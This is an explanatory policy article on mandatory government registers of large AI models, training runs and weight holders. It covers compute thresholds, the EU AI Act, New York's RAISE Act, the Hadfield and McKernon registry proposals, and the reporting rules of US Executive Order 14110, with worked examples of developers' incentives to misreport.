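# Mandatory registers of large AI training runs and of who holds model weights

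## What an official register would record, and why others might rely on it

An official register is a public authority's record of facts that people or companies must report by law. Most countries have registers of companies and land, and many also register medicines, chemicals and nuclear material. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes how registers help governments: officials learn who makes what, claimants know whom to sue, and lawmakers can apply later rules to a defined set of things.

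Several governments now want filings of this kind from AI developers. China announced a register of algorithms in 2021, according to *AI Model Registries*, a 2024 policy review by Convergence Analysis. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of their largest models. New York has opened a portal where the largest developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

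Such a filing may or may not be useful to people outside the authority. A hospital buying an AI service, an insurer pricing a policy against theft, a court trying to date an event and a foreign government counting large models would all like to treat an entry as true without verifying it themselves.

### Training runs, weights and compute thresholds

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts the numbers little by little to improve the output. A training run is all of that computation, up to the finished model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that training runs for the largest models usually take two to four months.

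A training run produces the model weights. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. In practice the weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run or alter the model without having the training data or repeating the run.

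The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that it uses. Chip makers instead quote speed in operations per second. Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the AI Act and 10^26 in the RAISE Act. Computation appeals to lawmakers as a measure because developers can estimate it before a run starts and because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler defend the threshold only as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. They call it a crude proxy for risk because some models above it will be harmless,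 some below it will be dangerous, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability.

For language models the standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut their text. The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes a second pass, backwards through the model, at about twice the cost, so four more. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out this count, and the European Commission (2025) cites them for it in its guidelines on the AI Act.

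Training a model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) on 2 × 10^13 tokens (twenty trillion) takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is twelve times the European threshold and a fifth above New York's.

The Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. For example, 30,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, running at 40% of peak for 10^7 seconds (116 days), would also perform 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

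The formula omits some computation, chiefly the part that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, but this rarely matters much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. Using the wrong parameter count can cause a larger error. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, activate only part of their parameters for each token, and only the active ones belong in the formula. If the trillion-parameter model above used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its run would come to 1.2 × 10^25, well below New York's threshold.

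Registers can also differ in which computation they count as part of a run. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, not later fine-tuning, which in their 2024 data usually added around 1%. New York counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well. The Commission goes further and includes the computation that produced synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. Two registers could therefore correctly record different figures for the same model, and a run near a threshold could be above it under one register's rules and below it under another's.

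### Developers, models, runs and holders of weights

A register can list any of these four, and most existing laws have settled for developers or models.

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, applies to companies that train models above the threshold and have revenue over $500 million. Each must file its names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, and the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. From the list, a customer can learn that a company of that name exists and has accepted that the law covers it, and a claimant can learn which company to pursue. The statute does not specifically require a company to report its models, the size of its runs or where its weights are held, though the office in charge may ask for more information.

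There is a case for recording only the company's name and owners. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should target large developers instead of models, because current products combine several models with other software and because criteria such as training computation may quickly go out of date. They are writing about regulation in general, but a similar argument applies to registers, since a company's name and owners stay accurate for longer than a description of its models. However, these details would be of very little use to an insurer setting a price for covering one particular model.

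Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", subject to the protection of trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues propose much fuller entries that would include parameters, training computation, the type and provenance of the data, security measures and test results. A customer could use such an entry to check that a product rests on a model the authority knows about, provided that the names and versions match. Their scheme requires registration before public deployment, so a model that a developer uses only in-house would not appear.

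A register of training runs would include that model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which his successor revoked in January 2025, required companies to report ongoing and planned training above 10^26 operations, according to Convergence Analysis. An entry based on such a report records when a computation took place and how large it was. That is useful to a court in a dispute over who trained what, or to a government that wants to know how many large runs are under way elsewhere. The entry contains almost nothing about what the model can do, because nobody knows that before the run ends.

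The same order called for information on who owned and who possessed the weights, and how they protected them. An insurer covering theft would want this more than anything else in the register, and so would a court that had ordered a company to delete a model. But holders of weights are harder to track than owners of land. A parcel of land has one entry in the land register, and a sale moves the title from one name to another, whereas someone who sends a file of weights normally still has it afterwards. A list of holders is complete only if somebody logs every copy, and thieves will not report theirs.

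### What the law can attach to an entry

Legal effect is whatever the law makes depend on an entry. It comes in four kinds, and one statute can combine several.

A *duty to file* is a legal obligation to submit information to a register by a deadline, as parents must when a child is born. Under *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* (ai-act-law.eu), the developer of a model above 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of it becoming known that it will. Such a duty gets entries into the register but does little by itself to make them accurate.

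A traveller who writes a wrong value on a customs form risks *false-statement liability*. The RAISE Act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

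*Permission to operate* works like a car's number plate, which the owner needs in order to drive even though it does not make the car safer. In New York, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statute requires the developer to file the statement and pay a share of the office's costs, but it does not require an inspection of the model beforehand.

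*Reliance protection* covers someone who trusted an entry in good faith, even if the entry was wrong. Land is the clearest example. Under Germany's civil code, a buyer who relies on the land register in good faith generally becomes the owner even if the registered seller did not own the land, and the true owner has to pursue the seller. Buyers therefore don't need to investigate how the seller acquired the land. The RAISE Act does not even create a private right of action, so a customer misled by a false statement must rely on other law, such as contract or fraud.

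### When a false entry pays

The following is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a developer treats a false entry as a bet. The lie pays when

G > p(F + L)

where G is the gain from the false entry, p the chance of detection, F the fine and L the other losses that follow detection, such as cancelled contracts and lawsuits. With G = $10 million and p = 0.2, F + L must exceed $50 million before the lie loses money on average.

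Actual fines can be far below $50 million. For false information in a disclosure statement, section 1428 sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day the developer fails to correct it, on top of any other penalty under the act. That is $365,000 a year, so it would take about 137 years to reach $50 million. Adding the $1 million for a first violation barely changes the total. On these numbers, nearly all the deterrence in New York would have to come from L. The European ceiling is much higher. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with a turnover of €5 billion, the maximum is €150 million, which is more than enough in this example if the Commission ever imposes a fine close to it.

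Stronger legal effect raises F and L. The trouble is that it can raise G too, because registered status becomes worth having. Where a filing is the condition for doing business, a false one is worth the whole market it opens. McKernon and colleagues want to require companies that use frontier models to verify that the models are registered, which would put real pressure on developers to file and would also make a bogus entry more valuable. The Commission's handling of its code of practice for developers shows how official standing acquires a price. It expects signatories to enjoy more trust, warns others that they may face more requests for information, and may count commitments under the code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. (Signing a code is a different act from registering, but the incentive is similar.)

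So a new legal effect discourages lying only if p times the increase in F + L is larger than the increase in G. At p = 0.2, the fine and loss together must rise by more than five dollars for each extra dollar of gain. If permission to operate raises G from $10 million to $40 million, F + L must rise from $50 million to $200 million just to keep the incentive to lie from growing.

The obvious alternative is better detection, since doubling p to 0.4 halves the required sanction, but this may be hard to achieve. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator compare a developer's hardware estimate with its parameter estimate, but they concede that the comparison would not detect fraudulent reporting, and the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. Reliance protection probably also lowers p, because a buyer who can safely trust an entry has less reason to check it.

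The inequality is only a rough guide, because nobody outside the company knows G and companies do not decide as one person. For example, the employee who signs the form may gain nothing from the lie but lose their career over it.

### False, missing and stale entries

Erben and colleagues separate developers who under-report a run from developers who never declare it. For a developer who never declares a run, G is the cost of all the duties it escapes, and p is the chance that the authority discovers the run. Discovering an undeclared run takes different evidence from checking a number on a form. Under Article 52, the Commission may designate a model as one with systemic risk if it learns of the model without having been notified. Outsiders are in a worse position because they can't tell why an entry is missing. When an insurer looks up a model and finds nothing, the run may have been below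 the threshold, the notice may not be due yet, the developer may be exempt, or it may be hiding the model.

A true entry can also be useless if it is out of date or too vague. New York requires renewal every two years, or earlier if the filed information changes materially or the model's ownership changes. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. The shorter interval looks right for a register of models, because Heim and Koessler estimate that training computation grows about fourfold a year, or about sixteenfold over New York's two-year renewal period.

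The Commission accepts an estimate of training computation that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate within 30%. For a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.84 × 10^26 to 1.56 × 10^26. New York's threshold lies inside that range, so someone with only the European figure could not tell whether New York's law covers the model. Fines for lying would not help, because nobody has lied. The Commission expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, which might settle the question for a reader with access to that document. But it also undertakes to protect the confidentiality of business information it obtains through supervision, so a customer or an insurer may never see the document.

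## The proposal for a national register of large AI models

Some of the main advocates of registers want most of each entry to stay secret. In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) urged governments to begin by finding out who was training the largest models. Officials then knew only what companies chose to publish, and companies could only guess what their competitors were building. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, had advised OpenAI since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which published the piece. Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publisher.

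They proposed that developers register any model above a threshold of size and capability, set near GPT-4's level or slightly higher. Size could be measured by the number of parameters or the amount of training computation. The developer would describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, in confidence, to a secure government office. It would not hand over the model or the data, so a breach of the register would not expose the weights. For the United States, they suggested an office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, and thought the register might be able to start under existing laws such as export controls.

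A developer that filed an inadequate or deceptive description would face substantial penalties and would, at a minimum, lose its registration. It could then no longer legally deploy the model, because the proposal would also make it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. This ban would apply to companies, individuals and government bodies that buy the service as well as to the developer, so customers would have a reason to ask for evidence of registration.

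Registration would not require the developer to meet any safety standard. Hadfield and colleagues contrasted this with the European Union's draft AI Act, which combined a public database with other duties. They also expected the register to distinguish scrupulous developers from others, because if officials could find a company that evaded such a light duty, it would deserve closer scrutiny from law enforcement.

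### What a developer would file

McKernon and colleagues, with Hadfield as a co-author, turned the proposal into a detailed design in September 2024. They gave example thresholds, chosen to exclude every model deployed before January 2024. A developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training computation
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data
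- at least 10^12 active parameters
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the model was trained mainly on data about a high-risk field, or has been shown to make dangerous work in one easier. The fields include nuclear technology, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can copy or improve itself.

The trillion-parameter model from the earlier calculation would meet two of the three general thresholds, those for computation and active parameters. If it used only a tenth of its parameters at a time, it would be below all three.

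The table summarises the main fields that McKernon and colleagues recommend.

| Subject | What the developer files | What the design leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, registration or tax number, address, emergency contact | Revenue, insurance and major clients, unless a government asks for them |
| Version | Family and version names, deployment date, current status, main uses | A full account of possible uses |
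| Size | Total and active parameters; training computation, including fine-tuning | |
| Data | Number of tokens and types of data, such as text, images or genetic sequences | Sources and copyright status, at first |
| Architecture | General type, kinds and number of layers, notable innovations | Detail that would let a competitor copy the model |
| Hardware | Total speed of the computing clusters; name of any cloud provider | Location of data centres |
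| Security | Measures protecting weights, private training data and source code | A list of who holds copies of the weights |
| Tests | Methods and results of the tests the developer ran | Any compulsory test |

The summary of the design includes the provenance of training data, but the detailed recommendation omits it for now because the authors expected strong resistance from developers. The design has few requirements on weight custody. A developer must report how it protects the weights and whether the public can obtain them, but not who else has a copy. The authors suggest that governments might record who has access to models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, as the United States does for dangerous pathogens.

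McKernon and colleagues considered requiring registration earlier than public release but decided against it, because developers cannot report test results or the computation used in fine-tuning until they have tested and fine-tuned the model, and because many experimental models are never released. They accept that a model could cause harm before release, for instance if someone stole its weights, and think governments should eventually monitor development too.

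Related versions of a model would form a family with one full entry, which would describe the most capable version on each measure, such as size or computation. A new version would need a full submission only if it exceeded the previous maximum by some margin, for example 20%, or came out long enough after the first registration. Otherwise the developer would report only its name. If the largest version in a family used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a new one that used 1.4 × 10^26, about 17% more, would need only its name added to the register.

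A company could try to game the register by putting all its models into one family. To discourage this, the proposal would apply any requirement triggered by one version to the whole family. It calls for twice-yearly updates partly because a company might weaken the security of an old model without releasing a new one.

This saves a lot of paperwork and probably suits a government that mainly wants to follow the most capable models. It would be less useful to a court, because a judge trying to establish what was in the version that injured someone might find only its name, listed beside figures for a larger related model.

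### Who could read it

In the 2024 design, only approved officials could read the full entry. The public could use a search page to check whether a developer had registered a particular model. Each registered model would have a unique identifier, and its developer would receive a digital certificate and a logo to show to customers.

McKernon and colleagues argue that the register should be confidential to protect commercial secrets and because criminals could learn from published test results how to misuse a model. They also argue that a confidential register would be quicker to set up, since developers would resist it less and officials would not have to settle in advance what the law allows them to publish.

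Two years later, in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) defended confidentiality by comparing the register to taxation, where the state sees commercial details that the public does not. In her account, the register is meant to let the government see what is being built, and other laws can deal with public transparency.

Outsiders would therefore learn very little from the register. A hospital could confirm that its supplier's model was listed, but an insurer would learn nothing about the security of the weights unless the developer told it separately. Other governments might learn more, because McKernon and colleagues want countries to share information and perhaps accept each other's registrations. If countries did accept each other's registrations, they would also accept any errors in them.

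Hadfield argues that registration should instead be public for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as buying goods or signing contracts with little supervision. Hadfield's reason is that someone harmed by a transaction needs to know whom to sue. The same argument could apply to at least some facts about models, because a confidential entry is not much use to a customer, insurer or claimant who needs the information.

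### How buyers would enforce filing

McKernon and colleagues rely mainly on customers to make developers file, with fines as a second line of enforcement. Suppose a phone maker wants to build an assistant on another company's model. The duty would work roughly as follows:

1. The phone maker finds out whether the model is above a threshold. If it is not, the duty does not apply.
2. If it is, the phone maker asks for the identifier and looks it up, or checks the certificate.
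3. In the contract, the developer gives a warranty, a binding promise that the model is registered or does not need to be. If the promise is false, the phone maker can claim damages.
4. Businesses that resell or build on the assistant ask the phone maker for the same assurance.
5. If the model should be on the register and is not, the phone maker has to choose another one or risk a fine that depends on the scale of use and, for a large company, its turnover.

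The developer then loses the sale, even if no regulator contacts it. The proposal compares this duty to those of banks to identify customers, of pharmacists to check that a prescription comes from a licensed doctor, and of employers to check that staff may work in the country. It does not seek to prosecute ordinary chatbot users, and it suggests delaying the duty by six to twelve months so that businesses can learn about it. Hadfield adds that the duty would reach foreign developers, who need customers in the country even if they have no office there.

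This seems a good way to get large commercial developers to file. A regulator with a small staff could not inspect every contract, but companies' lawyers routinely ask suppliers for this kind of proof.

The weakness is in the first step, because only the developer has the figures that determine whether a model is above the threshold. The developer of the model with a trillion parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens could tell customers that the model had 0.8 × 10^12 parameters and used 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. The formula would then give 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model would appear not to need registration. A customer could sue on the warranty if the truth came out, but would have no practical way to discover it.

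The buyer also can't tell whether an existing entry is true. The search page shows that an entry exists, and the certificate shows that it belongs to this developer. If the developer lied about its tests or security, both checks would still succeed, and the buyer would have done everything the law required. E-Verify, one of the systems the proposal cites, gives US employers a better check because it compares what a worker says with records the government already holds, while a register of models would hold only what the developer had sent it.

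Customers may also read too much into the logo. McKernon and colleagues call it a "stamp of approval" and compare it to the padlock in a web browser. The padlock means that the browser has a secure connection to the named site, not that the site's owner is honest, and the logo would similarly mean only that someone had registered the model.

Hadfield suggests that a buyer's software might check the register each time it calls the model. If the government suspended a registration, customers would know immediately and could stop using the model. Buyers would not rely on an out-of-date status, but they could still rely on a false entry. The check would be harder to apply to models whose weights anyone can download, since a business can run its own copy without calling the developer. Hadfield leaves open whether such internal use should require a check.

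### Whether the entries would be true

The 2024 design has two main incentives for accuracy: the loss of sales to customers who must avoid unregistered models, and a fine. The fine would be either a fixed daily amount or a percentage of annual turnover, and would rise with the seriousness and frequency of the violation. McKernon and colleagues do not give a percentage, but they cite the European Union's data protection law, which allows up to 4%. In the chapter on implementation, they do not propose inspecting or auditing entries, though earlier they mention audits as something a register might eventually make possible.

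Surprisingly, the proposal takes the duty to file from programmes such as the US one for dangerous pathogens, but leaves out the checks on whether the filings are true. In the US programme, inspectors confirm what laboratories disclose and officials carry out background checks on key staff. The proposal was meant to be light enough for governments to adopt quickly. That is a fair reason to leave out such checks, but their absence limits how far anyone should trust the register's entries.

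The proposal requires figures for computation and total parameters to be accurate within 10%, and the number of tokens within 5%. The margin for computation is much stricter than the European Commission's 30%. It is measured against "an independent assessment of the value", but the proposal doesn't assign anyone to make one.

An official could check the figures against each other using C ≈ 6 × P × D, but this check is weak. Suppose a developer overstates parameters by 10% and tokens by 5%, and understates computation by 10%, all of which the rules allow. The formula then gives 1.1 × 1.05 = 1.155 times the true computation, while the entry gives 0.9 times, a difference of about 28%. A developer that reduced all the figures consistently would show no discrepancy.

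Descriptions are harder to check than numbers. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that developers may keep their descriptions of a model's architecture vague because regulators will struggle to verify them. Checking security would take a team of experts or outside auditors.

The most thorough critique of registration is *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford paper by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024). It assesses whether a government could carry out four proposals for regulating AI, including registration. Cuéllar helped to write both the original proposal and this critique. Guha and colleagues point out that some claims in a filing can be checked only through in-depth audits, and that an agency may have neither the legal power nor the staff to conduct them. The threat of punishment does not remove the problem, because somebody still has to investigate.

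Registration may improve records somewhat even without audits. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register, and they think AI developers might likewise improve their internal controls. Hadfield similarly argues that a company required to describe its model to the government has to keep good records of what it has built.

Guha and colleagues also suggest having developers register their tests in advance, including the data and the measures of success, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. If a company registered ten tests and published only the best three, the register would show seven tests without published results. An official could notice this without knowing much about AI, so advance registration looks like one of the easier ways to make entries more reliable. It would not reveal unregistered tests or invented results.

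How much a developer gains from lying depends on what the register is for. Lying would win a developer access to the market only if an honest entry would have kept it out, and the 2024 design keeps nobody out. An honest developer with a worrying model gets the same certificate as everyone else. A developer therefore gains fairly little from a false entry, which protects a secret or avoids attention that might lead to regulation later. It would also risk a fine, which at 4% of a $5 billion turnover would be $200 million, or $40 million on average if the chance of detection were one in five. Losing registration could cost far more, although a government might hesitate to deregister a model that hospitals and banks were already using.

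### Theft, cost and expertise

A register that gathers the secrets of every leading developer would interest both spies and competitors. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge this risk, citing the theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015, and a break-in by a nun and two other pacifists at a site that held enriched uranium. To reduce the risk, they propose a register that would exclude model weights, training data, data centre locations and any design detailed enough to copy.

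But the register would still contain test results and descriptions of security, which insurers need most and thieves would also value. Leaving them out would make the register safer but much less useful. Competitors could also get the information legally. Guha and colleagues note that companies have used the US Freedom of Information Act to spy on rivals, so a confidential register would need to fall under one of that law's exemptions.

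Cost is a weaker objection for the largest models. Guha and colleagues worry that registration could burden academic researchers and open-source developers, who produce much of what the public knows about AI, and could favour big companies. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Stanford HAI's policy brief on the article, says that many concerns about licensing also apply to registration. However, a developer that can pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP can also pay staff to complete a registration form, and would already have most of the information.

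Small developers could reach the lower threshold for high-risk fields, which is 10^23 FLOP. A university biology group or a small company could do so in about thirteen weeks with a hundred of Nvidia's A100 chips running at 40% of peak speed. These may be the models a government most wants to know about, but their developers are also the least likely to have a compliance department.

Guha and colleagues doubt that governments have the expertise to run a register, and note that no single US agency has authority over all of AI. The advocates reply that governments would acquire the expertise by running one. Hadfield thinks the register's staff could become the core of a future regulator. McKernon and colleagues want governments to do the work themselves, because outsourcing delays that learning and can create conflicts of interest. Their examples are the credit-rating agencies before the 2008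 financial crisis and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft.

The reply is reasonable in the long run. In the first few years, though, the officials reading the entries would be learning from the companies they were supposed to check, and would be most likely to miss a false but plausible entry.

### Whether the threshold picks out the right models

Because training computation is only a crude proxy for danger, some proposals instead select models by what they can do. One of these, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) by Markus Anderljung and others, concentrates on models whose abilities could seriously threaten public safety. Guha and colleagues object that researchers have no agreed way to measure such a risk. Users can also add abilities after release by fine-tuning a model or connecting it to other software, and a developer could adjust a model so that it did not meet the test for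 registration.

A threshold based on computation is easier to apply but goes out of date. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in September 2024 would take 10^25 by around the start of 2027. A register with a fixed threshold would miss more and more models as capable as those it was set up to record.

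Hadfield answers that the threshold marks the point beyond which the government does not know what models can do, and was never intended to show where danger begins. This is a good answer for a register that only gathers information, but it creates a practical difficulty because the threshold should then rise as officials become familiar with larger models, while Guha and colleagues expect regulators to have to lower it as smaller models become more capable. Hadfield accepts that smaller models may need regulation one day, so a government could need two thresholds, one for learning about new models and one for keeping track of capable ones.

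### From register to licence

Guha and colleagues distinguish registration, which is close to ticking a box, from licensing, where an official reviews an application and may refuse it. They warn that the two tend to merge in practice. McKernon and colleagues insist that their register is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation and recommend that it include no licence or compulsory standard. But they also say that once better safety tests exist, developers should have to run them to register, which would in effect make registration a form of licensing.

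Others have combined a register with risk management from the outset. A member of a Canadian parliamentary committee said witnesses had suggested a federal register in which companies would assess risks and submit a plan to reduce them, according to openparliament.ca. The member was asking another witness whether the idea was too complex.

In 2023 Hadfield and her co-authors proposed removing from the register any developer that filed deceptive descriptions. Hadfield's latest version goes further and also describes registration as an "off-switch". If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not yet looked for, the government could suspend registrations and quickly halt the use of a model.

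Such a power could be valuable in an emergency, but it changes the incentive to tell the truth. Let M be the value of the market that a developer would lose through suspension and q the chance that an honest report leads to suspension, with p and F again the chance of detection and the fine. Honesty costs qM on average. Lying costs p(F + M). The developer does better by lying when

qM > p(F + M)

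With no fine, this reduces to q > p, so lying is more profitable whenever the truth is more likely to bring a suspension than a lie is to be detected. If M is $1 billion, q is 0.3 and p is 0.2, honesty is more profitable only if the fine exceeds $500 million. These numbers are invented, and the calculation makes honesty look slightly better than it is, because a liar keeps whatever it earned before detection.

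A government could reduce q by promising developers time to fix a dangerous ability before any suspension if they report it promptly. Hadfield does not propose such a protection. Without one, the developers with the most alarming test results would have the strongest reason not to report them.

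## US federal reporting of training runs and weight possession

The United States briefly had a reporting duty much like the one Hadfield and her co-authors had proposed. On 30 October 2023, three months after their article, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require developers to report their largest training runs and who held the resulting weights. The department conducted one mandatory survey and proposed a permanent rule, but President Trump revoked the order before the rule was final. Members of Congress have since introduced bills that would go further, but none has become law.

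### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) covered companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that they intended to. The order defined this as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards against misuse. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

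Companies had to keep the government informed about:

- ongoing and planned training, and how they protected it from physical attack and hacking
- who owned the weights, who possessed them, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

Asking about ownership and possession separately made sense, because a developer may own weights stored on another company's computers, and a thief possesses weights without owning them.

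The order also required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and computing power. This would have given officials a rough check on the reports of training runs. The smallest reportable cluster, running at 40% of peak speed, could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. If a company reported such a cluster but no large run, officials would have had a reason to ask what the cluster was for.

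The check had a large gap, though, because a cluster too small to be reported could still train a model above the reporting threshold. A capacity of 10^20 operations per second takes about 100,000 H100-class chips. The run in the earlier example, which used 30,000 such chips for 116 days, would have exceeded the threshold for models, but its cluster would have been less than a third of the reportable size.

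Another clause required Commerce to propose rules under which cloud companies would have to report any foreign customer that used their computers to train a large model. Each report would give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the run. These reports would come from someone other than the developer, evidence of a kind that McKernon and colleagues' design lacked. But they would not have covered American customers, so they could not have confirmed what most of the leading developers reported about themselves.

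### A defence law as the legal basis

Congress had not passed a law on AI reporting, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defence. Commerce set out the legal argument in its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). The act allows the president to require reports and records, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony when needed to administer the act. These powers specifically cover studies of whether industry can support the national defence, and Commerce already used them to survey other industries.

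The main legal doubt is whether a power to study industry extends to permanent supervision of one technology. A survey normally ends, but these reports would have continued every quarter. Some of the questions, such as whether a model could copy itself, also concerned public safety more than military supply. Commerce's own announcement made the rule sound more like regulation than an industrial survey. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency in charge, said the information was vital for ensuring that the technology would "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability".

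Commerce answered that the act defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security and critical infrastructure. It argued that officials needed to know which companies could supply advanced models, whether those models were reliable enough for military equipment, and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. It also wanted to prepare for foreign adversaries and terrorists who might use such models to develop weapons.

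This is a fairly strong argument for asking about the security of weights, since the armed forces can hardly depend on a model that an enemy has altered. It is weaker for a model with no likely military use. The rule never became final, so no court had to decide whether it was lawful. Even if a court had upheld it, a power to collect information would not obviously let Commerce forbid anyone to train or sell a model, so this legal basis could support mandatory reporting but probably not a licensing requirement.

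### The proposed rule

The rule would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. Universities were not exempt. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15.

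A company would have had to report if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The process had several stages:

1. The company emailed a notification by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October, covering its plans for the next six months.
2. Commerce sent questions about training, ownership and possession of the weights, security, and red-team tests. The company had 30 days to answer.
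3. If a filing was incomplete, the company had 14 days to correct it after Commerce gave notice. If an answer needed clarifying, it had seven days.
4. A company with no further large runs or clusters had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row, after which it could stop filing.

A developer planning to start a run in August would therefore have notified Commerce by 15 April, and officials could have had its answers by early summer. But a developer that decided on 20 April to begin a two-month run on 1 May would not have had to report it until 15 July, after the run had ended. Companies usually plan such expensive runs further ahead, so this delay may rarely have mattered.

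Commerce changed some of the technical conditions. Models trained on biological data would get a separate survey. A cluster no longer had to be in a single data centre to count, which would have made it harder to avoid reporting by spreading chips over several buildings. Commerce also raised the threshold for the speed of a cluster's internal network from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

The rule's wording left some room for developers to avoid reporting. The order had counted all the computation used to train a model, while the rule applied to a "training run" above 10^26 operations and defined a run as any process by which a model learns from data. A developer that used 0.8 × 10^26 operations for the main training and 0.4 × 10^26 for later reinforcement learning, or 1.2 × 10^26 in total, could argue that these were two runs, each too small to report.

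The provisions on weights had a more serious weakness. Commerce's explanation of the rule said that companies would report any changes to their earlier information each quarter, but the proposed legal text required a company with no new large run or cluster only to affirm that fact. The text did not clearly require such a company to report giving a copy of its weights to a partner. The rule also did not define possession, so it was unclear whether a cloud provider storing an encrypted copy would count. A company could stop filing after seven quarters without a new large run or cluster, even if it still held the weights.

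The rule also did little to verify that answers were true. Its correction procedure covered incomplete filings but not false ones. The new section set no penalty for lying, although knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a federal crime. Commerce could have tried to use its Defense Production Act powers to inspect records and take sworn testimony, but the rule did not schedule any inspections.

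Commerce asked for comments by 11 October 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, submitted *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024). It recommended broader quarterly reports on tests and safety practices, a confidential channel for employees of AI companies, and a register of large collections of chips. The last two would probably have improved accuracy more than the broader reports, because they would have given officials evidence that the developer had not written.

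The answers would have been as attractive to thieves as the entries in McKernon and colleagues' register. Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, but the proposal did not specify a secure system.

### What the government collected

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. According to the proposed rule, the department used this survey to collect the information the order called for. The survey seems to have been the only round of reporting. Quarterly reports would have begun under the final rule, but *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in Georgetown University's AGORA database of AI laws and policies, still describes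 the rule as a proposal that was never finalised.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A second order, published on 31 January (Federal Register, 2025), told officials to immediately review everything the government had done under the first.

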